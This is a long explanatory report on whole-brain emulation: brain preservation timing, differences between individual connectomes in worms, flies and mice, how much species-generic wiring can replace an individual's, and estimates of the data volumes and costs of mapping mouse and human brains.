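The greatest obstacle to preserving a human brain may be the delay before fixation begins. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, explains that once blood stops flowing, blockages form in the vessels, the surrounding cells swell, and the vessels tighten and break down. Preservatives then reach only some parts of the brain.

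Nectome, a company that sells brain preservation, has used pigs to test how soon after cardiac arrest preservation must begin. Its procedure is designed to follow a physician-assisted death. Technicians must start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, according to the abstract in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. The company says the connections between neurons can be traced throughout the preserved brains, but its paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

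In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Nectome's founder gives a stricter limit of 12 minutes, based on experiments in rats. She says a human brain she began preserving about 90 minutes after death was the best-preserved whole human brain she had seen, but an outside neuroscientist who reviewed the images did not think its neurons could be traced. Nectome has a financial interest in showing that its faster procedure works, though this failure counts against preserving people after a longer delay. An outside evaluator watched the company preserve a rat, chose the samples at random and judged them traceable. The evaluator then recommended Nectome for a $550,000 investment, which it received.

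Ordinary brain donation takes much longer. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a woman who was autopsied 20 hours after she died. Doctors removed her brain and soaked it in fixative for two weeks. Synapses were still recognisable in a small sample, but holes had formed throughout much of the tissue. *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2025) notes that imperfect preservation is common in brain banks and can make tissue unsuitable for some research. Even if synapses hold all of a person's memories, a brain preserved this late may no longer show which neurons those synapses connected.

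## Whether the anatomy of the species can stand in for one person's brain

When a preserved brain is damaged or a scan misses something, a modeller could try to fill the gap with knowledge of other people's brains. Some borrowing is unavoidable. For example, the rule that links a synapse's size to its strength has to come from studies of other brains. How much a modeller can borrow depends on which features of a brain are common to the species and which are particular to one person.

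| What the model needs | What other people's brains could supply |
|---|---|
| Rules for how channels, synapses and learning work | Nearly everything, apart from the effects of rare genes or disease |
| Types of neuron and their typical properties | Most of it, though neurons of one type vary |
| Layout of brain areas and main pathways | Most of it, though size and folding vary |
| The branches of each neuron | Typical shapes only |
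| Which neurons connect | Probabilities only |
| The strength of each synapse | The typical range only |
| Memories and learned skills | Nothing specific to the person |

### Differences between genetically identical worms

*C. elegans* should be the easiest animal in which to replace an individual's wiring with the wiring of its species, because every worm has the same neurons. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms at ages from hatching to adulthood. They raised the worms on the same food at the same temperature.

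The worms' neurons had nearly the same shapes and touched the same neighbours, but about 43% of the connections between cells varied from worm to worm without a consistent trend. Most of these variable connections were weak. In adults they averaged 1.4 synapses each, compared with 6.6 for the stable connections, so they contained only 16% of all synapses.

Connections from motor neurons to muscles varied least, and the outputs of neurons that release neuromodulators varied most. Witvliet and colleagues suggest that the precise placement of these neurons' synapses matters less because their chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue.

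Since the worms had the same genes and were raised in almost the same conditions, much of the variation probably came from chance events during development. Even perfect knowledge of the worm's genome would therefore not be enough to predict one worm's wiring.

### Differences between flies, and between two halves of one fly

Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared three half-brains, two from the FlyWire brain and one, called the hemibrain, from another female fly. They sorted the neurons into types and counted a connection wherever one type had at least one synapse onto another.

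Only 53% of the connections in the hemibrain also appeared in FlyWire. As in the worm, connections with more synapses were more likely to recur. A connection with more than ten synapses in one half-brain appeared in the others over 90% of the time, and these connections contained about 79% of all synapses. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given half of the FlyWire brain.

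Even a connection that both flies had could be much stronger in one than in the other. Connections with 30 synapses in the hemibrain had 29 on average in FlyWire, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13, and 5% had only one or two. Some of these differences come from errors in the maps, because the software misses some synapses and adds others that don't exist. Schlegel and colleagues estimated that 65% of the variation in strength between the two sides of the FlyWire brain was within the range such errors would produce.

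The two sides of the FlyWire brain also shared only about 60% of their connections, not much more than two different flies did. So much of the difference between two flies is probably developmental noise, which has little to do with what makes a fly an individual. An emulation might get many weak connections wrong without behaving like a different fly.

The mushroom body, which the fly needs for learning about smells, is a harder case because it differs between individual flies. It has about 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side of the FlyWire brain but only 1,917 in the hemibrain. In the most affected type of Kenyon cell, each cell received input from just under 6 kinds of smell neuron on average in the FlyWire brain, compared with nearly 9 in the hemibrain. In a simple model, each arrangement was close to the best one for telling smells apart, given the number of cells.

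Two flies could presumably learn smells equally well. But the smell inputs to Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, are largely random, so a cell that helps store a memory in one fly may have no counterpart in the other. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* says its map of one fly should be useful for studying any normal fly, but that Kenyon cells vary a great deal. The species' wiring is therefore a poor substitute for an individual's in a part of the brain where that individual's memories matter most.

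### What researchers know about mammals

Nobody has mapped even one whole mammalian brain at the level of synapses, so researchers can't compare two. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest mapped piece of human brain is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. People had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its neurons.

The best complete comparison is in *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome*, for which Lu, Tapia and colleagues (2009) traced every motor axon in six copies of a small muscle that joins a mouse's ear to its skull. Each muscle had about 15 axons and 200 muscle fibres. The smallest axons connected to one fibre and the largest to 37. Each muscle had a similar mix of large and small axons, which lets a mouse increase the force of a movement gradually by recruiting larger and larger axons.

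Lu and colleagues ranked the axons in each muscle by size, which let them match each axon with its counterparts in the other muscles. The counterparts branched differently, even on the left and right sides of the same mouse. No two muscles had the same wiring diagram, though all of them followed the same general plan.

This supports the idea of a species-generic emulation. A modeller who knew the rules could generate a new wiring diagram for the muscle, and it would probably work as well as any of the six. It is less informative about copying a person, because the position of a branch in an ear muscle is unlikely to store a memory.

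The muscle also shows how a statistical model can go wrong. In development, axons compete for muscle fibres, and normally only one axon keeps each fibre. Suppose a modeller knew that each of 15 axons connects to a fifteenth of the fibres, and chose each axon's fibres independently. The chance that a given fibre had no axon would be:

(14/15)^15 = 0.36

About 70 of the 200 fibres would be paralysed, and many others would be connected to two or more axons. Every axon would have the right number of connections, but the muscle would not work properly. The modeller would also have to include the competition between axons.

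### Why small animals can share data

An identifiable neuron is one that biologists can recognise in every member of a species. If one laboratory measures the voltage of the neuron RID in one worm and another finds which peptides RID releases in a second worm, a modeller can use both results to describe the same cell. Randi and colleagues combined recordings from many worms in this way. Modellers can also combine results from different animals for much of the fly's brain. Schlegel and colleagues found that 59% of the cell types they matched between brains had just one neuron on each side.

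Large brains have far more neurons of each type. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that there might be as many as 10,000 types of neuron. If a human brain's 86 billion neurons were spread evenly among them, each type would have 8.6 million members. Measuring one of these neurons would help a modeller describe its type, but the modeller could not tell which of the millions in another person's brain was the same neuron, and so could not tell which one's connections to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore think modellers will probably have to treat every neuron in a large brain as unique.

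Sebastian Seung is more hopeful in Scientific American. If all neurons of one type behave alike, researchers need to model each type only once, and every uploaded person could share those models, with only the connectome unique to each person. The worm, by contrast, has about 300 neurons of about 100 types, so the models of its neurons might contain more information than its wiring.

A rough calculation supports Seung's comparison. A database of rat cortical neurons has 420 measurements for each cell, covering its electrical behaviour, shape and genes. At 4 bytes per measurement, a catalogue of 10,000 types would take about 17 megabytes. A table giving the probability of a connection between every pair of types would take another 400 megabytes, so both would fit on an ordinary phone.

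However, Seung's argument depends on neurons of the same type being interchangeable. If learning also changes how easily individual neurons fire, some of the information unique to a person will be missing from the connectome.

### Markram's statistical brain and Seung's objection

Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, tried to build cortex from statistics. His laboratory measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of many types of neuron and built a detailed model of each. The project placed these model neurons in a virtual block of cortex, found where axons came close to dendrites, and placed synapses at some of those points.

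The project chose the contacts using Peters' rule, which predicts connections from proximity. In the simplest version, every contact has the same, independent chance of becoming a synapse.

Markram wanted to reconstruct a typical piece of cortex from data that no single animal could provide. The data he listed as necessary included the number of neurons, how common each type is, and the number of synapses per connection. For this purpose, the model only had to resemble normal cortex, just as a generated ear muscle would only have to work like a normal one. He also made a more ambitious promise in a 2009 lecture, to simulate a human brain within ten years.

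Seung was interested in uploading particular people. He praised the realism of the neurons in Markram's Blue Brain project but objected that it had no cortical connectome to use in connecting them. In his view, Markram had modelled the parts that everyone shares but guessed the connections, which make each person different. He added that Markram could include real connectomes once they existed.

Part of Seung's objection applies to a typical brain too. If real wiring follows rules that the coin toss leaves out, the model will be wrong for every member of the species. *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits* describes how the Blue Brain team found a problem of this kind. The team kept about 4% of the possible contacts at random, the fraction needed to match the measured density of synapses along axons, but this rule could not account for the number of synapses.

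Treating each possible synapse as an independent coin toss can underestimate how often two neurons share several synapses. Suppose two neurons come close together at ten places, and each place has a 4% chance of having a synapse. Under independence, the neurons have a 34% chance of sharing at least one synapse but only a 6% chance of sharing two or more. Nearby neurons in the cortex that do connect, however, often share several. Fares and Stepanyants (2009), in *Cooperative synapse formation in the neocortex*, compared possible and actual synapses between pairs of neurons and argued that synapses form cooperatively rather than independently.

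Better statistics could correct these errors. A modeller could make a second synapse between two neurons more likely if they already share one, or make neurons with similar visual responses more likely to connect, as they are in mice. The result might be a good model of typical cortex. But better statistics would not show which of the possible contacts were synapses in one person's brain, so Seung's objection still holds for copying an individual.

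### How much a generic rule leaves open

The missing information can be estimated from the fraction of possible synapses that are real. Stepanyants, Hof and Chklovskii (2002), in *Information storage capacity of synaptic connectivity patterns*, counted a possible synapse wherever an axon passed close enough to a dendrite for a spine to bridge the gap. The fraction was 0.26 in mouse neocortex, 0.18 in rat hippocampus, and between 0.12 and 0.23 in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. One in five is a reasonable round figure, though none of these measurements comes from people.

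If a contact has a probability p of being a synapse, finding out whether it is one provides this many bits of information on average:

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

H(0.2) = 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72 bits

This is less than the one bit in a fair coin toss because "no" is the likelier answer. A brain with 10^14 synapses would have five times as many possible contacts, so the total is:

5 × 10^14 contacts × 0.72 bits = 3.6 × 10^14 bits = 45 terabytes

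The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, which take up less than 0.8 gigabytes at two bits per letter. The wiring would therefore contain more than 50,000 times as much information. This comparison alone doesn't prove that genes don't fully determine the wiring, because short instructions can produce a long and intricate result. The genetically identical worms are better evidence, because the same instructions produced different wiring.

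A modeller who knew every neuron's shape and chose one contact in five at random would get the right number of synapses. But each of the person's real synapses would have only a one in five chance of appearing in the model.

The 45 terabytes could be too high, because the calculation assumes that every contact has the same independent chance of being a synapse. *Conserved neural circuit structure across Drosophila larval development revealed by comparative connectomics* reports that, in fly larvae, the fraction of possible synapses that were real ranged from 0.01 to 0.47 across connections. Suppose the chance were 1% for half the contacts in a human brain and 39% for the other half, and a modeller could tell the halves apart by neuron type. The average would still be 20%, but the uncertainty would fall from 0.72 to 0.52 bits per contact, reducing the total to about 33 terabytes. Cooperation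 between synapses would reduce the total further.

The figure could also be too low. It holds only if the modeller already knows the path of every axon and dendrite, which an atlas of the species would not provide. It also leaves out the strength of each synapse, which could add 59 terabytes at 4.7 bits per synapse. If the brain has 10^15 synapses instead of 10^14, every total is ten times larger.

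Many of these bits may not affect behaviour. The two sides of a fly's brain do similar jobs with different weak connections, and mice can move their ears with many different wiring patterns. If only one bit in a thousand mattered, 45 gigabytes would remain, still more than 50 times the size of the genome. Researchers don't know what fraction of the bits matter, or how to tell which ones do.

### A borrowed spinal cord

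The spinal cord is one of the most plausible parts to borrow. But the person might still lack some learned control of their body, even after the copied brain spent months adapting to a generic cord. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that spinal neurons learn and that the networks for standing and stepping are flexible. A dancer's emulation might remember a routine but have to relearn some of the movements.

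The months of near-paralysis would also be a problem for animal research, because researchers judge an emulated animal largely by how it moves. Using a substitute cord would save little work, because the human spinal cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as the brain, and weighs 2.5% as much. Scanning the person's own cord would make more sense, if it has been preserved. The same choice arises for the retina and for the clusters of neurons that help control the internal organs.

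A generic spinal cord could work because the copied brain could correct for its errors. If the dancer tried to lift her arm and it moved too far, her brain could detect the difference from the movement she intended and adjust. But if the parts of the cortex that held her memories were generic, nothing left in the model could restore those memories.

### Filling damaged parts of a scan

Generic tissue could also fill gaps in a person's scan. If a large volume is lost, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest generating neurons and connections from models of typical tissue, aiming to keep the whole network's function unchanged. Statistics from the parts that scanned successfully could guide the models, so the patch would at least resemble the rest of that person's brain.

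Whether this worked would depend on what the missing tissue did. A patch in an area that controls breathing might need only to produce a normal rhythm. A patch in an area that stored memories might let activity pass through normally without restoring the memories. The person would then resemble someone who had recovered from a small brain injury.

Thin gaps can do more damage than their volume suggests, because long axons cross them. One scanning method damages a strip up to 5 micrometres wide where neighbouring blocks of tissue meet. Suppose software matches the two ends of a cut axon correctly 99% of the time. An axon that crosses 100 gaps has only a 37% chance of reaching the right destination in the model:

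0.99^100 = 0.37

At 99.9% accuracy, the chance rises to 90%. Generic wiring would not solve this problem, because the software has to trace that particular axon. Sandberg and Bostrom think reliable matching is probably possible if the gaps are narrow enough for the patterns on both sides to line up.

### A generic brain trained on a diary

If no usable brain tissue remained, modellers could start with an emulation of a generic human brain and train it on records of a person's life. Unlike a language model trained on the person's diary, the emulation would already have human emotions, perception and ways of learning, so it might respond to a new situation much as people usually do. It would still be only a simulation of that particular person.

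The main objection is that the records don't contain enough information. Zanichelli and colleagues, discussing a language model, argue that a diary contains far less information than a modeller would need to work out the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, the language model would probably make up a plausible answer. A true emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

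A diary of 1,000 words a day for 60 years would contain about 130 million letters and spaces. English text contains roughly one bit of information per character, because readers can often guess what comes next, so the diary would hold about 16 megabytes of information. The brain's wiring is estimated to hold nearly three million times as much.

Sixty years of continuous video of a person at one megabit per second would take up about 240 terabytes, more than the 45 terabytes estimated for the wiring. But most of that data would be about rooms, weather and other people. The video would also show only the person's behavior, and different brains can produce the same behavior in familiar situations. It might never reveal a grudge the person kept secret or a language they stopped speaking as a child.

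Recordings of her whole brain would help a little, but they would be too coarse to show which synapses to change.

A defender of this method could reply that resemblance is enough, because a social role-fit emulation only has to fill the person's role or, at most, convince people who knew her. A model trained on her letters, work and conversations could plausibly do her job well or comfort her family.

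This reply is reasonable if filling the role is the goal. But whether the model convinced people who knew her would depend on who asked the questions. A colleague might ask only about things in the records, while a sister might soon ask about something outside them. The model could also pass every test her friends thought of and still lack most of her memories, which an individual emulation must keep.

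To distinguish an accurate emulation of a person from a generic brain trained on her records, researchers could ask each several hundred questions about private facts that her records don't mention, then compare the responses with answers she sealed before she died. The accurate emulation should answer about as well as she would have, while the generic brain should do no better than someone who had read all her records and made sensible guesses.

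### What a species-generic emulation would be

A species-generic emulation might have a human-like mind. Its makers could not build it by averaging many people's brains, because the average of several working circuits may not itself work. They would have to generate one particular set of connections from the rules of the species, as development does.

The emulation would also need an upbringing. The rules of the species can provide the ability to learn a language but not the words of English. The makers could raise the emulation from something like infancy, in a simulated body, with people to teach it. Or they could take the wiring for language from an adult's scan, but that might also copy some of the adult's memories.

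Either way, the result would not be a copy of the person whose brain was missing. A second brain generated from the same rules would differ in its wiring by chance, as the genetically identical worms did, and its experiences would then add to the differences.

A generic emulation could still be useful for research. Sandberg and Bostrom expect high demand for virtual test animals, which scientists could use to test ideas faster and more cheaply than with living ones. A virtual mouse for drug testing would need to react as mice generally do, but wouldn't need any particular mouse's memories.

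## What it costs to scan a brain in finer detail

Emulating a particular person requires a scan of that person's whole brain, because an atlas of the species doesn't show how one person's brain is wired. Nobody has yet scanned even a mouse's whole brain finely enough to map its synapses, so all the costs of scanning mouse and human brains are estimates, and some of them differ by a factor of ten or more.

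### How voxel size affects the amount of data

A scan divides tissue into small boxes called voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. If each voxel is a cube with edge s, a brain of volume V contains:

number of voxels = V / s³

Halving the voxel side length s gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many voxels. The images take up eight times as much storage, and a microscope that records a fixed number of voxels per second takes eight times as long.

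The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (nm) wide and the gap across a synapse is 20 to 30 nm, so researchers usually want voxels of 10 to 20 nm, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A human brain of 1.2 litres has a volume of 1.2 × 10^24 cubic nanometres. With 10 nm voxels, a scan would contain:

1.2 × 10^24 / 10^3 = 1.2 × 10^21 voxels

At 2 bytes per voxel, this is 2.4 zettabytes, or 2,400 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes because human brains vary in size. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would need about 1 exabyte.

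| Voxel edge | Mouse brain, in exabytes | Human brain, in exabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nm | 0.064 | 154 |
| 10 nm | 1 | 2,400 |
| 5 nm | 8 | 19,200 |
| 2 nm | 125 | 300,000 |

Real scans support this arithmetic. The cubic millimetre of human cortex described earlier produced 1.4 petabytes of images, which scales up to about 1,600 exabytes for a whole brain. All the world's digital storage in 2025 came to an estimated 16,000 exabytes, and a scan at 2 nm, the width of the space between the membranes at a gap junction, would need almost 19 times that. Labelling the proteins in gap junctions would locate them with far less data.

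In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap set a target resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nm. Each voxel would have a volume of 1,250 cubic nanometres, so a human scan would contain 9.6 × 10^20 voxels, only a fifth fewer than with 10 nm cubes. The amount of data has therefore hardly changed since 2008, but the older target is finer within each section and much coarser in depth. An axon 50 nm wide that ran parallel to the cut might appear in only one or two sections and be easy to lose.

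### Costs at each stage

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a report on mapping a mouse's connectome with electron microscopes. Schons gives the report's figures for imaging and proofreading in his essay for Asimov Press. The figure for automated tracing comes from E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation that adapted Wellcome's estimates.

| Stage | Estimated cost for one mouse brain |
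|---|---|
| Imaging, with 20 microscopes running for five years | $200–300 million |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons automatically | $800 million |
| Proofreading by people | $7–21 billion |

Before imaging, technicians have to cut the brain into sections 30 to 100 nm thick. A human brain is about 167 millimetres long, so it would need more than five million sections at 30 nm. Current equipment handles samples about a millimetre thick, so technicians would first have to cut a large brain into slabs, and clean cuts become harder as the brain gets bigger. Some microscopes avoid thin sections by using an ion beam to shave 5 to 20 nm off the surface of a block and imaging what is underneath. This gives better depth resolution but destroys each layer, so nobody can image it again.

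The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. They can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but downtime and sample changes reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million. At 200 million voxels a second each, 20 microscopes would take four years to image a mouse brain, and one would take about 190,000 years to image a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain in a decade would require about 30,000 microscopes.

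They also estimate that microscope time costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. Even at $1,000 an hour, imaging a mouse brain would cost about $700 million, more than twice Wellcome's estimate. A project that bought its own microscopes and kept them running might pay less.

When software traces the neurons, it can split one into pieces or merge two into one. Rare errors matter because axons are so long. With a section every 20 nm, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the software made one mistake per 10,000 images on average, its chance of tracing the whole axon correctly would be:

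(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 = 0.7%

People have to find and fix these errors. Schons writes that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has larger and more complex branches. The 40 hours seems to apply only to the hardest cases, because Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* gives about 100,000 person-years for a whole mouse brain, or roughly three hours for each of its 70 million neurons.

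Estimates of proofreading costs also vary. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the Wellcome report for a cost "upwards of $1 billion", while Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites the same report for a cost of $10 billion for the whole map. E11 Bio says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of a project's cost, although the figures in the table give 86% to 95%. On any of these estimates, a mouse map would cost billions of dollars at 2023 prices, mostly for proofreading.

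A finer scan might save some of that money, since sharper images lead to fewer tracing errors. If halving the voxel edge raised the costs of imaging and automated tracing eightfold, those two stages would cost an extra $7.7 billion. Reducing proofreading by 37% would cover the increase if proofreading would otherwise have cost $21 billion. If it would have cost $7 billion, even eliminating proofreading would not save enough.

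### Storing the images

Compression would make storage a smaller obstacle to scanning a human brain. One method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making neurons harder to trace. At that ratio, a human scan would take up about 19 exabytes instead of 2,400, though backups would double or triple that. A one-year scan would produce about 600 terabits of data a second before compression. By comparison, Google has reported moving up to 13,000 terabits a second within its data centres. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a well-funded project could handle the data if it compressed the images and processed them on site.

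However, the compression method's developers checked whether software could still trace neurons, not whether it could still estimate the strength of a synapse. A project could save more space by keeping only the finished map and deleting the images. The wiring might take only 45 terabytes, about a fifty-millionth of the size of the uncompressed scan. But the images also show vesicles and other structures inside cells, and nobody yet knows which of these an emulation needs, so early projects will probably have to keep the images.

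### The falling cost per neuron

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen over about 40 years from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. These figures are adjusted for inflation and include preparation, imaging and proofreading.

The $100 figure does not apply to mammals, because their neurons are larger. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) estimates that a mouse brain has more than 28,000 times the volume of a fly brain, or about 57 times as much tissue to scan per neuron. E11 Bio puts the volume ratio at only 6,500, which would mean 13 times as much tissue per neuron. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

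He calculates that for a whole connectome to cost $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. A zebrafish neuron now costs about $100, or 10,000 times the human target.

### The case for a $100 million mouse map

In 2026, Schons projected that researchers could map a full mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He based this on three advances: expansion microscopy, protein barcodes, and PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research.

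Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel, lets researchers replace electron microscopes with cheaper light microscopes. Light microscopes cannot separate features closer than about 250 nm, but swelling the tissue to 20 times its original width moves features that were 12.5 nm apart to 250 nm apart.

Swelling the tissue does not reduce the number of voxels needed, and swelling it 20-fold in each dimension increases its volume 8,000-fold. A mouse brain would grow to about 4 litres and a human brain to 9,600 litres, so technicians expand thin slices, typically 50 to 70 micrometres thick.

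So far, expansion microscopes have been either detailed or fast. LICONN, the method that Tavakoli and colleagues used to trace neurons in mouse cortex, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain. Another system, ExA-SPIM, imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but its resolution of 250 nm across and 750 nm in depth is far too coarse to trace every neuron. It costs $175,000 to $250,000 and records 946 million voxels a second. Nobody has yet shown a microscope recording LICONN's small voxels at that speed, but one that did would image a mouse brain in about seven years, and seven of them could do it in about a year.

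Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. In E11 Bio's method, PRISM, viruses carry genes for 18 proteins into a living animal's brain. Each neuron receives a random selection of the genes and fills with the proteins they encode. After the animal dies, technicians expand the tissue fivefold and use antibodies to reveal which proteins each neuron contains. If two pieces of axon on either side of a damaged section contain the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron.

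Eighteen proteins, each either present or absent, allow 2^18, or 262,144, possible barcodes. Addgene's *E11 Bio PRISM Collection*, a catalogue entry for the DNA used in the method, puts the number that antibodies can detect at more than 100,000. E11 Bio (2025) estimates that its barcodes are more than 750 times as diverse as earlier colour-labelling methods, which had a few hundred hues. If 100,000 barcodes were used equally often, about 700 of a mouse's 70 million neurons would still share each one. Software could usually tell these neurons apart by their positions, unless two were close together.

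In about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with single-colour labelling. It also matched pieces of neurons across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, which could help with tracing long axons that cross many cuts.

But Zanichelli and colleagues report that even a recent virus designed to reach the brain through the bloodstream gets into only 5% to 20% of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so PRISM cannot label an already preserved brain. Anyone who wanted their brain barcoded would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death.

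PATHFINDER works on electron microscope images and needs no genetic changes. It generates several ways to join fragments into a neuron, and a neural network trained on real neurons scores how plausible each resulting shape is. Its developers report that it speeds up proofreading by up to 84 times.

Schons says PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If this means an hour of a person's work, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. At $10 an hour, a rate Zanichelli and colleagues use for outsourced proofreading, that would cost $74 million. This is far less than $7 billion, but it would leave only $26 million of Schons's $100 million for everything else. His projection therefore seems to require still more automation.

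The savings from the three advances may not multiply either. PATHFINDER and barcodes both reduce proofreading, so a project that used one would have less to gain from the other. PATHFINDER might also perform worse on images of expanded tissue than on the high-quality electron microscope images its developers tested it on.

In the same essay, Schons also estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions each, assuming that software does almost all the proofreading. Mindplex's *A roadmap for whole-brain connectomics* reports that E11 Bio hopes to cut costs by up to 100 times and map a mouse brain in five years. A hundredth of $10 billion is $100 million, which is close to Schons's estimate, but the two projections may agree because they share assumptions rather than because they rest on independent evidence.

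There is little evidence yet that the field is on course to meet the projection. The component technologies have progressed, but a mouse brain is about 50,000 times the size of the sample in the PRISM demonstration. E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology* still listed the paper as a preprint in August 2026. A US National Institutes of Health programme launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a full map by 2033, two years after Schons's five years would end. In September 2025, Huang, Katz and colleagues wrote in *Autoproof* that the cost of proofreading was the current bottleneck in making larger connectomes.

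Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the FlyWire map, now plans to run smaller projects rather than map a larger brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The projects would serve researchers who lack access to electron microscopes and let them compare samples.

### Scaling the cost up to a human brain

A human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. Multiplying a cost per mouse or per neuron gives very different totals:

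| Starting point | Method | Cost of a human map |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million per mouse | Multiply by the ratio of neurons | About $120 billion |
| $100 million per mouse | Multiply by the ratio of volumes | $240 billion |
| $100 per zebrafish neuron | Multiply by 86 billion neurons | $8.6 trillion |

None of these figures is a forecast. The two lower ones start from a price that nobody has achieved. The highest assumes costs will stop falling, but it also uses the price for a tiny fish's neurons, which are much cheaper to map than a mammal's. All three assume cost rises in proportion to brain size. A project that bought thousands of microscopes might pay less for each one, and its software would improve as proofreaders corrected more neurons. But a human brain would create problems that a mouse brain does not, such as cutting much larger slabs cleanly and following axons over much longer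 distances.

Schons makes a similar calculation and estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. His optimistic budget for the first human emulation, by the late 2040s, is also tens of billions, even though it would include a map, so it must assume further savings. He says his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and that a human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

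### The added cost of molecular labels

The totals above cover only structure. Labelling receptors and ion channels, which could help a modeller estimate how neurons and synapses behave, would require more staining and imaging and produce more data.

A microscope can distinguish only a few fluorescent colours at once, so technicians have to stain the tissue in rounds. They add antibodies for a few proteins, take images, wash the antibodies out and start again with different ones. At three proteins per round, 30 proteins would take ten rounds. The time antibodies need to soak in grows roughly with the square of the tissue's thickness, so a slice twice as thick takes about four times as long. Thinner slices stain faster, but the software then has to trace neurons across more cuts.

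Each label adds another set of images. At ExA-SPIM's speed and coarse resolution, imaging 30 labels in a mouse brain would take one microscope a month. With LICONN's small voxels, the same job would take one microscope about 200 years, even at ExA-SPIM's speed. For a human brain, 30 labels at 10 nm would produce 72,000 exabytes, more than four times the world's storage capacity in 2025.

The labels might not need to be imaged in such fine detail. Synapses are 200 to 800 nm wide, so once the structural scan has located them, 40 nm voxels could probably show how much of a protein each one contains. These voxels would be four times as wide as those in the structural scan and have 64 times the volume, so the 30 labels together would produce 30/64, or about 47%, as much data as the structural scan. Predicting some labels from the structural images, as Tavakoli and colleagues did, could reduce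 the cost further.

Schons warns that accurate models might need hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few. With 300 labels, even 40 nm voxels would produce nearly five times as much data as the structural scan, and the staining would take 100 rounds.

### Why researchers cannot record every neuron in a living mammal

Recording a person's neurons before death could supply some of the same information as labels, but more money alone can't remove the physical limits on imaging living tissue. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can see individual neurons only near the surface of a human brain, which is about 93 millimetres high. Ordinary fluorescence microscopes reach 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres into the brain. Two-photon microscopes, which use infrared light that scatters less, reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres. Three-photon microscopes use even longer wavelengths and reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres,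 but they usually work more slowly and heat the tissue more.

Speed is also a problem. Schons calculates that sampling every neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second in a mouse and 17.2 trillion in a human. The largest optical recordings in mice capture about a million neurons twice a second, or 2 million measurements a second. Covering the whole mouse brain would require 7,000 times as many. These microscopes also scan a laser from point to point, so recording more neurons leaves less time for each one and makes the signal noisier.

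Calcium indicators, like the one in the worm experiments, are slow. Even one of the fastest takes about 40 milliseconds to lose half its brightness. A neuron firing 100 times a second would produce about four more spikes in that time. Indicators that respond directly to voltage are faster but dimmer, and the bright light they require damages cells. In one recent experiment, researchers used them to record just over 300 neurons in mouse cortex at 400 frames a second for more than 20 minutes.

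Electrodes can detect single spikes wherever they reach, but inserting them damages tissue. If each probe could record 1,000 neurons, ten times as many as surgeons have recorded with one probe in a person, recording every neuron in a human brain would take 86 million probes.

Scanning from outside the head avoids damaging the brain but captures less detail. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that rise and fall over about ten seconds, and each cubic millimetre combines signals from tens of thousands of neurons. Ultrasound can track blood flow, and higher frequencies could in theory resolve single neurons, but tissue absorbs them much more strongly.

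These limits are less severe in small animals. Researchers have recorded from about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain at once, though too slowly to catch every spike. But even in the tiny worm *C. elegans*, the best recordings cover only about half the neurons, partly because the worm twists and moves its head too quickly for software to follow.

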